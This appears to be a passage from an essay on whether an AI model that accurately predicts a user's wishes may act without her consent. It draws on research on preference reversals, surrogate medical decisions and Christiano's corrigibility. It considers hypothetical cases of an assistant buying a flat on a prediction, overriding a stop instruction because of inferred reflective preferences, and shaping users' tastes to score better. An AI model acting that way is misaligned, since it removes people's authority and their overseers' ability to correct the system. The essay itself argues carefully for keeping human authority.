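Ana's inconsistency also limits what a check can show. Even an assistant that understood her perfectly would fail one check in ten on those two flats. Someone would have to ask her again to find out whether the assistant had made a mistake or her mood had affected her answer.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty with facts by looking up the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, reports experiments on fact-checking. Combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. Shi and colleagues likewise accepted only tasks whose reference answers were at least 90 per cent accurate. Neither project could have measured who was right about which flat Ana wants, because the only reference answer would have to come from Ana herself.

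In the paper by Jain and colleagues, people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the evidence it had found. This result should still apply to checks on predicted preferences. If Ana is testing the assistant's prediction about her, she should see the flat and the survey and give her answer before she hears the prediction.

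Checks of this kind have a value that the off-switch game leaves out. Even if the assistant already knows what Ana will say and learns nothing from her answer, Ana or the company that made the assistant may learn from it that the assistant was right. People could therefore have a reason to keep giving verdicts after the AI had stopped learning from them. That reason would weaken as the AI's track record grew, though more slowly for unfamiliar decisions, where past success is a poorer guide. Checking would also protect people less against an AI that could recognise when they were doing it.

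Steiner adds that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one, because an AI can influence real people. That is a fair worry, but outsiders can ask real members why they voted as they did, while they can question predicted members only through the AI that predicts them. Even an accurate prediction of the committee's verdict might not have the same authority as a real verdict.

### Preferences people make as they answer

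Steiner and Bridgers both assume that there is usually one verdict to predict, but there may be several. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews evidence that people often build a preference while answering a question about it. The review opens with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's calls, particularly when a choice is important, complex and unfamiliar, such as choosing a home.

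Much of the evidence comes from experiments with bets. In one, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

The safer bet and the long shot are both worth 9 chips on average. When people chose which to play, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen to play the safer bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher, so their preference reversed between choosing and pricing.

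People who persist in this pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose someone would buy or sell the safer bet for 8 chips and the long shot for 20, but would rather play the safer bet. If she holds the long shot, she will swap it for the safer bet, sell that for 8 chips, and buy back the long shot for 20. She then holds the bet she started with and has 12 fewer chips. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants kept making trades like these.

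The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the reversals, but the reversals remained in an experiment that ruled out 13 possible explanations. Later researchers eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for being inconsistent. These markets may have trained people to want something consistent, which is at least as plausible as the view that they revealed fixed preferences people already had.

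Most reversals happened because people put too high a price on the long shot, apparently because they started from the big prize and didn't adjust down far enough. "Too high" here means only higher than the person's choices imply, and choices have quirks too, so Slovic warns against concluding that choices are accurate and prices are biased. In one study, 67 per cent of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4 per cent would choose the one that saved more lives. People seem to give extra weight to the most important feature when they choose, perhaps because that makes the choice easier to justify.

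If Ana's ranking of light and quiet is like this, the assistant might predict perfectly that she will pick the quiet flat when it asks her to choose, but offer more for the light one when it asks her to name a price. Even then, it couldn't tell her which flat she preferred, because it could get either answer by choosing how to ask. If she corrected it, she wouldn't be fixing a mistake about an existing preference, because she didn't have one.

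Slovic and two colleagues compared two ways of asking people what they value. One is to act as an archaeologist and try to uncover values that are already there, and the other is to act as an architect and help people build values they can defend. Slovic says that in the second case, truth lies in the process rather than the outcome. An AI could be an excellent architect, but that skill is different from knowing Ana's preference better than she does. The AI would have to set out the trade-offs fairly and show her where her answers conflict, without steering her. Whether it had done so would depend partly on whether she still accepted the process once she understood it.

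### A change of mind or a lapse

People who have formed a view may still answer differently when asked again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add, and any record of violent crime. People judged 60 pairs in each session, and six of the pairs came up twice every time, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed between three and five sessions, usually about two days apart.

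When a pair was repeated, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. People who weighed more features were less consistent.

These percentages understate how often two answers to the same question would conflict. If someone departs at random from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, two of her answers will differ 32 per cent of the time. The usual answer is also just the one she gave more often, so someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would appear to depart from it only about a third of the time.

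The figures give a rough error rate for the earlier calculations about deference. If Ana's usual answer were her considered preference, and she departed from it as often as these people did, the assistant would stop deferring on an equal-stakes purchase once it was between 80 and 94 per cent sure of what she preferred. But choosing between strangers who need a kidney is very different from choosing a home, and inconsistency is not the same as error, since Ana could ask for a flat near her office every time and always be wrong about what she preferred.

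Behaviour alone can partly distinguish a change of mind from noise, because a change of mind should last and noise should come and go. If Ana chooses quiet three times and then light three times, she has probably changed her mind, although three answers of each kind would fall into two unbroken runs by chance one time in ten. With five of each, the chance is less than one in a hundred.

An AI should not always follow a lasting change in a person's choices. About half the people in the study came to rely more heavily on a few features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and stopped considering everything, or may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should go by their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second. The researchers conclude that records of choices, even over several sessions, don't contain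 the reasons needed to tell which explanation is right.

If people went back to weighing more features after a month's rest, or when they were paid to take care, tiredness would be the better explanation. But if someone who is rested and careful has stopped giving weight to a patient's children, her further choices won't show whether she has corrected a prejudice or forgotten something she cares about. That depends on whether she would stand by her earlier view or her current one.

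The assistant could ask Ana, but her answer may be a poor guide to how she chooses. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them, and compared their answers with the weights implied by their choices. The mismatch was largest among people whose choices on repeated pairs were most stable, probably because they relied on very few features but named several. So if Ana says, "I've stopped caring about noise", the assistant should check this against the flats she likes.

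"I was in a hurry in January, so ignore that list" is a different kind of statement. Part of it is about her circumstances, and the assistant may know from her calendar that she was in a hurry even if she has forgotten. In the rest, she rejects the list. A good enough model could predict that too, but the models in HugAgent often failed to predict when people would change their views. So for now, a person who says she has changed her mind is usually telling an AI something it doesn't know.

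A far more capable assistant might predict in March that Ana would disown her January list by May. It would then learn nothing from hearing her do so. But if Moran is right, disowning the list is partly how she stops wanting what is on it, rather than a report that she has already stopped. It would also give everyone else their first evidence that the assistant had been right about her in March.

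## Whether a correct prediction can replace the person's choice

Suppose Ana's assistant has predicted her answers correctly for so long that nobody doubts its predictions. On Monday it finds a flat and correctly predicts that she will say yes if it shows her the flat on Tuesday. It has access to her money, so it could buy the flat at once instead of waiting to ask. Her answer would add no information about what she wants, so if getting that information is the only reason to ask, the assistant may as well buy the flat.

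Even if an AI correctly predicts that Ana would say yes, many people would still want it to ask her. That might be a habit from a time when nobody could predict people this well, or her saying yes might do something that a prediction of it can't.

### What a yes does

A choice can be evidence of what someone wants, and it can also be an act that changes what other people may do. A patient who agrees to an operation tells the surgeon something about her preferences. She also gives permission, and without it the same cut would be an assault. Promises and votes work in a similar way. If a friend can see that you are about to promise to help him move house, you still haven't promised, and you can make other plans without breaking your word. A pollster who could forecast every ballot would know the winner in advance, but the winner would take office because people voted. (This is one reason to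 doubt that a predicted committee has the authority of a real one.)

On this view, the assistant may spend Ana's money on a flat only if she has authorised it by doing something, such as saying yes or signing a contract. On Monday she has done neither, so the assistant lacks her authorisation even though it knows she will agree on Tuesday. People who reject this argument usually reject the requirement for authorisation. They think what matters is whether Ana gets what she wants, and that asking permission was only ever a good way to make sure she does.

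The prediction that Ana will say yes on Tuesday can also come true only if the assistant asks her. If the assistant buys the flat on Monday, the prediction becomes a claim about what she would have said, which nothing can confirm. An assistant that regularly used predictions in place of her answers would stop collecting the answers that had shown it was accurate.

Permission changes the earlier calculations about deference. Suppose the flat is worth 10 to Ana, the assistant is certain she will say yes, asking her costs $a$, and buying without her permission counts as a loss of $c$. Buying at once is worth $10-c$ and asking first is worth $10-a$, so the assistant should ask whenever

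$$a < c.$$

The assistant's uncertainty about Ana doesn't appear in this comparison. In the off-switch game, the benefit of asking shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes sure of her answer. Here the benefit stays the same, because her yes improves the outcome without revealing anything. (Someone who thinks of permission as a strict right would object to giving $c$ a number at all, since a large enough gain could then outweigh it.)

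A correction that the assistant foresaw can still inform it in one sense, by changing what it may legitimately do. Suppose it predicts that Ana will call off a purchase at noon, and she does. It learns nothing about her preferences, but it had her permission to go ahead at eleven and now it doesn't. Similarly, a driver who knows exactly when a traffic light will change still has to treat green and red differently. Ana's authority here resembles constitutive authority, except that her act creates or removes a permission instead of a preference.

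### Whether asking is a formality

If the answer is certain, asking for it can seem pointless and even harmful. The flat might sell on Monday night. Ana might be at work, asleep, or tired of questions, and a capable assistant could have hundreds of decisions a day to ask her about. Bloom and Paul, in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, imagine a website that you know is better than you at choosing books for you to read. If your goal is to be happier, you should just let it choose.

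Ana can avoid most of these drawbacks by giving permission in advance. She might tell the assistant to renew her insurance, order the groceries, and take any flat by the park below a certain price. Giving this standing permission is also her choice, and she can limit or withdraw it. So the assistant can respect her choices without asking about each one, and its predictions can help it stay within what she meant. But it can't treat a prediction that she would give permission as if she had given it, because the prediction would then replace her choice to give permission.

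The stakes also matter. Bloom and Paul point out that people let a partner or even a waiter choose their dinner, but balk at making big decisions this way. Their main example is an economist with a tempting job offer. She could hire a benevolent AI that works out which job people like her have enjoyed most, chooses for her and, for a small extra fee, turns the other job down. Afterwards she would probably say she was happier than she would have been otherwise.

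Bloom and Paul both think a person would lose autonomy if an AI's correct prediction replaced her choice, because she wouldn't have made the decision herself. Autonomy doesn't require good reasons, so a person who picks a hotel because its name reminds her of her honeymoon still chooses autonomously. Bloom thinks most people would be comfortable with the AI's analysis if they made the final choice. Paul thinks a major decision also requires a person to imagine each possible life from the inside, partly because the choice will change what she wants. Someone who becomes a dentist may be glad she didn't become a pianist, though she might have been just as glad to be a pianist if she had chosen that instead. An AI could correctly predict that she would be glad of either choice, but that wouldn't tell her which to make.

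Much of this argument relies on impersonal decisions feeling wrong, and that feeling could fade as people got used to them. The argument from permission doesn't depend on that feeling. Ana might be delighted with the flat and still think the assistant had no right to buy it.

She might also agree that the flat suited her values perfectly. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, calls decisions "authentic" when they match a person's values and "autonomous" when the person makes them freely. People can freely act against their values, and they can be forced to act in line with them. Although nobody forced Ana to do anything, the Monday purchase is closer to the second case, because it fits her values but she had no part in it.

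Sharadin's *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* gives a more practical reason for keeping real answers. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions can improve its score by learning what people want or by making their wants easier to predict. Sharadin compares this to evidence that recommendation algorithms lead viewers from mild to more extreme content. Ana's assistant might shape her tastes in the same way without anyone intending it. Asking her wouldn't prevent this, because her answers would reflect her altered tastes. But an occasional real refusal would give her or someone else a chance to notice the change.

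### Patients who cannot speak

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital were unable to decide for themselves when a key medical decision was due. Someone else, usually a relative, then has to decide for them. Ethicists call this person a surrogate.

Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order for such decisions. If patients can decide, their decision comes first. If they can't, the surrogate should follow any instructions they gave earlier, ideally in a written advance directive. If they left no instructions, the surrogate should use their values and past choices to work out what they would have wanted. If those are unknown too, the surrogate should choose whatever would benefit them most.

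Substituted judgment means working out what the patient would have wanted. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that it is right to do what she would have decided. Even if an AI answered the factual question perfectly, its answer would not support the moral claim.

Even predicting what a patient would choose is hard. In studies of hypothetical treatment decisions, surrogates gave the patient's own answer about 68 per cent of the time. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, which is when the patient's preference matters most.

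Earp and colleagues begin with a woman they call S, who is 26 and in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed estimating a patient's preference from surveys of people of similar age and background. Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model on S's own emails, posts, medical records and, ideally, answers she gave to questions about treatment while she was well. Surveys might show that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, while the personalised model might predict that S would want it.

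In early tests, AI has predicted patients' choices about as well as surrogates do, or somewhat better. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, a choice experiment by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's choices between two cancer treatments and predicted 20 more. It was right 70.5 per cent of the time, or 69.9 per cent when the researchers picked the 28 choices at random, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real cancer patients' answers, so the experiment is better evidence of how well GPT-4 can recover a pattern of trade-offs than of how well it can predict a frightened person's decision.

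In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up study on kidney transplants by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly predicted a synthetic patient's choices 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80 per cent after seeing five. One choice between two kidneys reveals little about a person, so much of that accuracy probably came from knowledge of what most patients prefer, such as a kidney that works for longer.

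*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's prototype, which was accurate up to 70.6 per cent of the time. Two of the prototype's developers had earlier criticised the whole idea of such predictors. Tests of these predictors need many patients to be informative. In a test with 12 patients, for example, the average accuracy would fall by 5 percentage points if the model were 50 per cent accurate instead of 80 for two of them.

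Researchers can't run this kind of test on the patients the predictors are meant for, because scoring a prediction requires the patient's own answer. They have to study people who can still give one and ask them about imaginary situations. Earp and colleagues admit that even asking patients after they recover can't establish whether a prediction was correct, because an illness may change what they want.

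### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors are unnecessary when a patient has already written about the relevant choice and unhelpful when she hasn't. Suppose Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If she had recently messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than living like that on a machine, her family could read the message themselves. A predictor would hide useful context, such as whether she was joking and how long ago she wrote it. If she had never written anything relevant, the predictor would rely on patterns in other people's text. It might then tell her family, in her own writing style, that she wanted life support, and they would have no way of knowing that the answer was a guess.

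The most likely case is a mixture. Suppose Alice had spent most of her life in a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and had often defended that view. Lately she had told a friend she had doubts, while still repeating the church's view to her family. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the view that appears most often in its training data, which may no longer be hers.

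Marchegiani would rather use AI to search a patient's records and show the family the patient's own words, for and against, with dates and sources. Marchegiani acknowledges that a family that is already torn may be left with quotations on both sides, and that searching private messages could expose an affair or a loss of faith the patient had kept secret.

The dilemma is weaker if the evidence about Alice can include more than what she said about treatment, because a person's choices can form a pattern that no single choice shows. In the lottery experiment described earlier, none of a participant's 13 choices was a statement about how she felt about risk, but together they helped an AI predict her next ones. A predictor could find a similar pattern in Alice's life even if she had never said what treatment she wanted. Marchegiani would probably reply that such a pattern isn't a value she has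 expressed. That is a moral objection, separate from whether the prediction would be accurate.

The two designs can also be combined. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could give its reasons. For example, it could cite an email in which the patient, writing about an acquaintance's father who could not communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. The family could then read the email and judge for themselves.

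### Whether an accurate guess respects the patient

Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that even if a predictor were always right about what patients would have chosen, following it wouldn't respect their autonomy, because respect for autonomy requires more than delivering the right treatment. Annoni thinks predictors could still be worth having because they honour a patient's identity and ease some of the strain on relatives, but that they can't replace the patient's own decision.

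Funer and Hempeler similarly distinguish predictions from advance directives. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A woman who signs one gives evidence of her wishes and also decides in advance what others are to do. If a model inferred the same wish from her emails, her family would have evidence of what she wanted, but she would not have made that decision.

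One of Annoni's arguments applies directly to Ana. If giving patients what they would have chosen were enough to respect their autonomy, it would be enough for patients who are awake too. A doctor could then secretly give a patient a placebo, reasonably assuming she would prefer it, and claim to have respected her autonomy. That is plainly wrong, so Annoni concludes that a correct guess is not enough to respect any patient's autonomy.

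Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and takes different forms in different situations. If a patient can choose, her current choice has clear priority, and deceiving her undermines that choice even if the deception fits her values well. If she can't, following her values respects her more than following other people's opinion of what is good for her. They add that Annoni's standard would rule out many accepted practices, including emergency treatment of unconscious people and broad consent, in which donors let researchers store their tissue for future studies.

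According to Marchegiani, Annoni rejects this argument on the grounds that the preference must come from a specific act of self-determination by the patient. Donors who give broad consent have performed such an act, but unconscious patients in an emergency have not, so the emergency example is harder for Annoni to answer. It may show that doctors can be right to act simply because the patient needs help, even if they aren't respecting anyone's autonomy.

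Which side seems right depends partly on the meaning of autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty (making one's own decision) from autonomy as authenticity (getting what fits one's preferences). Prediction may do a lot for authenticity, but it does nothing for sovereignty. As noted in the survey's discussion, a human surrogate doesn't give the patient sovereignty either, so this objection isn't specific to AI.

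### What carries over to people who can speak

On both sides' views, Ana should decide for herself. Annoni thinks a prediction can't replace anyone's decision. Earp and colleagues defend using predictions only for people who can't decide, and say explicitly that predictions should not override those who can. The medical debate therefore gives the assistant no precedent for buying the flat on Monday based only on a highly accurate prediction, since it can phone Ana and ask.

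The assistant would have a precedent for acting on its prediction if it couldn't reach her. Suppose a pipe bursts while she is on a long flight. The assistant can reasonably hire the plumber she would have hired and tell her when she lands. If the flat by the park was about to sell while she was in the air, the assistant might look for a step she could undo, such as a refundable deposit, and leave the purchase to her.

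A predictor's aim should also depend on whether the person can make the choice herself. Earp and colleagues consider a patient whose terror of needles would have made her refuse an injection that her deeper values favoured. They think a predictor should go by the deeper values, so doctors treating her while she is unconscious should not withhold the injection because of her fear. But if she is awake and says no, her deeper values don't entitle the doctors to inject her. The doctors can offer her a tablet or help her with the fear. Ana's assistant might similarly be right that nerves are making her refuse a flat, but it would still have to accept her refusal.

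Predictions are also useful as drafts. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a predictor could fill in a person's advance directive while she is well, for her to edit and approve. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put at least as much effort into tools like this as into prediction. If she reads the draft and approves it, the model's guess becomes her decision. Ana's assistant could prepare the whole purchase in the same way, so that she only has to sign.

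Drafts and advice may come to be treated as decisions. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a predictor were as accurate as its supporters hope, doctors and relatives might have a moral or even legal obligation to follow it. Something similar could happen to people who can speak for themselves. If Ana's bank knew that the assistant was nearly always right about her, it might start to expect her to justify her objections.

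### The wish to stay in control

The agent Christiano describes stops when told to because the person wants it to stop, whether or not it learns anything from the instruction. This relies on the fact that people want to stay in charge of their own affairs, as well as wanting things like flats. An AI that knew Ana well would know that she wants to stay in charge of hers.

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that this wish is much easier to predict than most. An AI doesn't need a very accurate model of someone to work out that she wants her robot to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. If the assistant is considering a plan because it would get round Ana's objections, it can hardly fail to notice that she would object. Yudkowsky has replied that this only looks easy to humans. Christiano disagrees because he thinks judging whether a described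 plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan.

If Christiano is right, the assistant could be badly wrong about Ana's taste in flats and still defer to her. This is an important advantage over the off-switch game, where a mistaken theory of her errors could make the robot ignore her. Christiano also points out that an AI designed like the one in that game can end up working against someone if its conclusions about her values differ slightly from those she would reach on reflection. He accepts that a system that learns to defer could still fail in situations unlike its training.

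The assistant may still give too little weight to her wish not to be overruled. If it puts a fixed value on that wish, high enough stakes will outweigh it, as they outweighed the fixed bonus for deferring. A well-informed assistant might know that she minds being overruled much more when a lot is at stake, but it would still weigh her wish for control against other things she wants.

Christiano has since explained that the preferences in question are the ones people would have on reflection. These can conflict with a person's instructions. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to stop, but it concludes that on reflection she would rather it carried on. If it followed her reflective preferences, it would carry on. Christiano accepts that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that doesn't always defer, but suggests that designers may want to enforce deference anyway in case the AI has misjudged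 what people would prefer.

If Ana has a right to decide, by contrast, the assistant must stop when she says so, even if it thinks she would prefer otherwise on reflection or would hardly mind being overruled. She would keep the right even if she rarely cared about being overruled, just as someone who never votes keeps the right to vote. She could choose to hand over some decisions, but the assistant couldn't make that choice for her by predicting that she would be happy to.

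Christiano's argument may still be the more useful of the two to engineers. A right sets a standard for how an AI ought to behave but doesn't make it behave that way, whereas Christiano describes a motive that an AI could have. But that motive is weakest when the AI believes it has found an exception, which is when Ana would most need the right.

### What people's mistakes cost

The main objection is that people make mistakes, and an AI that defers to those mistakes will let people lose much of what they value. Ana may turn down a flat she would have loved, or refuse a treatment that would have saved her life. Critics of Christiano's approach apply this objection to whole societies. They argue that an AI that defers to its users' errors will achieve less for them than one that correctly understands and pursues their goals, and that it will do worst where other AI systems are ready to exploit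 those errors.

The earlier example with equal stakes, in which Ana is wrong one time in ten, gives a rough idea of how much she loses by keeping the right to decide. Going ahead was worth 9 and deferring to her 8.5, so she loses about 6 per cent of the value. If the assistant were always right, going ahead would be worth 10 and deferring 9, a loss of a tenth. In this model, the share she loses can never exceed her own error rate. A loss of that size is modest for a person choosing flats. But if she were wrong four times in ten about investments she barely understood, she could lose four tenths of their value, and a single refusal of treatment could kill her.

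Christiano replies that deferring to people doesn't mean carrying out every detail of what they say. Someone who tells an AI to start a car company because she has heard that car companies make money probably wants the money and control over it. The AI can propose a better business and leave her in charge. This avoids much of the loss from deferring to people, since most people don't insist on the methods they name. It doesn't help if she understands the proposal and still wants to make cars.

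At that point the AI can argue with her, suggest that she start with a small factory, or ask again in a month. It has to do this honestly, because the experiments with AI explanations suggested that people are too easy to persuade. If she still chooses cars, a right to decide means that the AI builds them, even though she may lose a lot of money. Defenders of the right have to accept that, as doctors in many countries already accept a competent adult's refusal of life-saving treatment.

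They can also question the objection's comparison between a person who makes mistakes and an AI that correctly understands her goals. In practice, she would be giving up her veto to an AI that believed it understood them, as did the assistant with the theory about nervous buyers. If it overruled her wrongly, she would lose both the flat she wanted and her means of correcting the mistake. The case for overruling her becomes stronger as the evidence for the AI's accuracy grows, but that evidence is hardest to get for rare and irreversible decisions, where her own mistakes would do her the most harm.

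The right also has limits. If Ana were delirious with fever and ordered the assistant to sell her flat, it should wait until she was well. But this exception could undo the right if the assistant decided for itself when she was unfit to choose, especially if it treated a bad choice as proof that she was unfit. She could then make only the choices it agreed with. So the assistant needs a test of her fitness that doesn't depend on what she chose, such as whether she can explain what selling the flat would mean, and someone else should be able to check the result.
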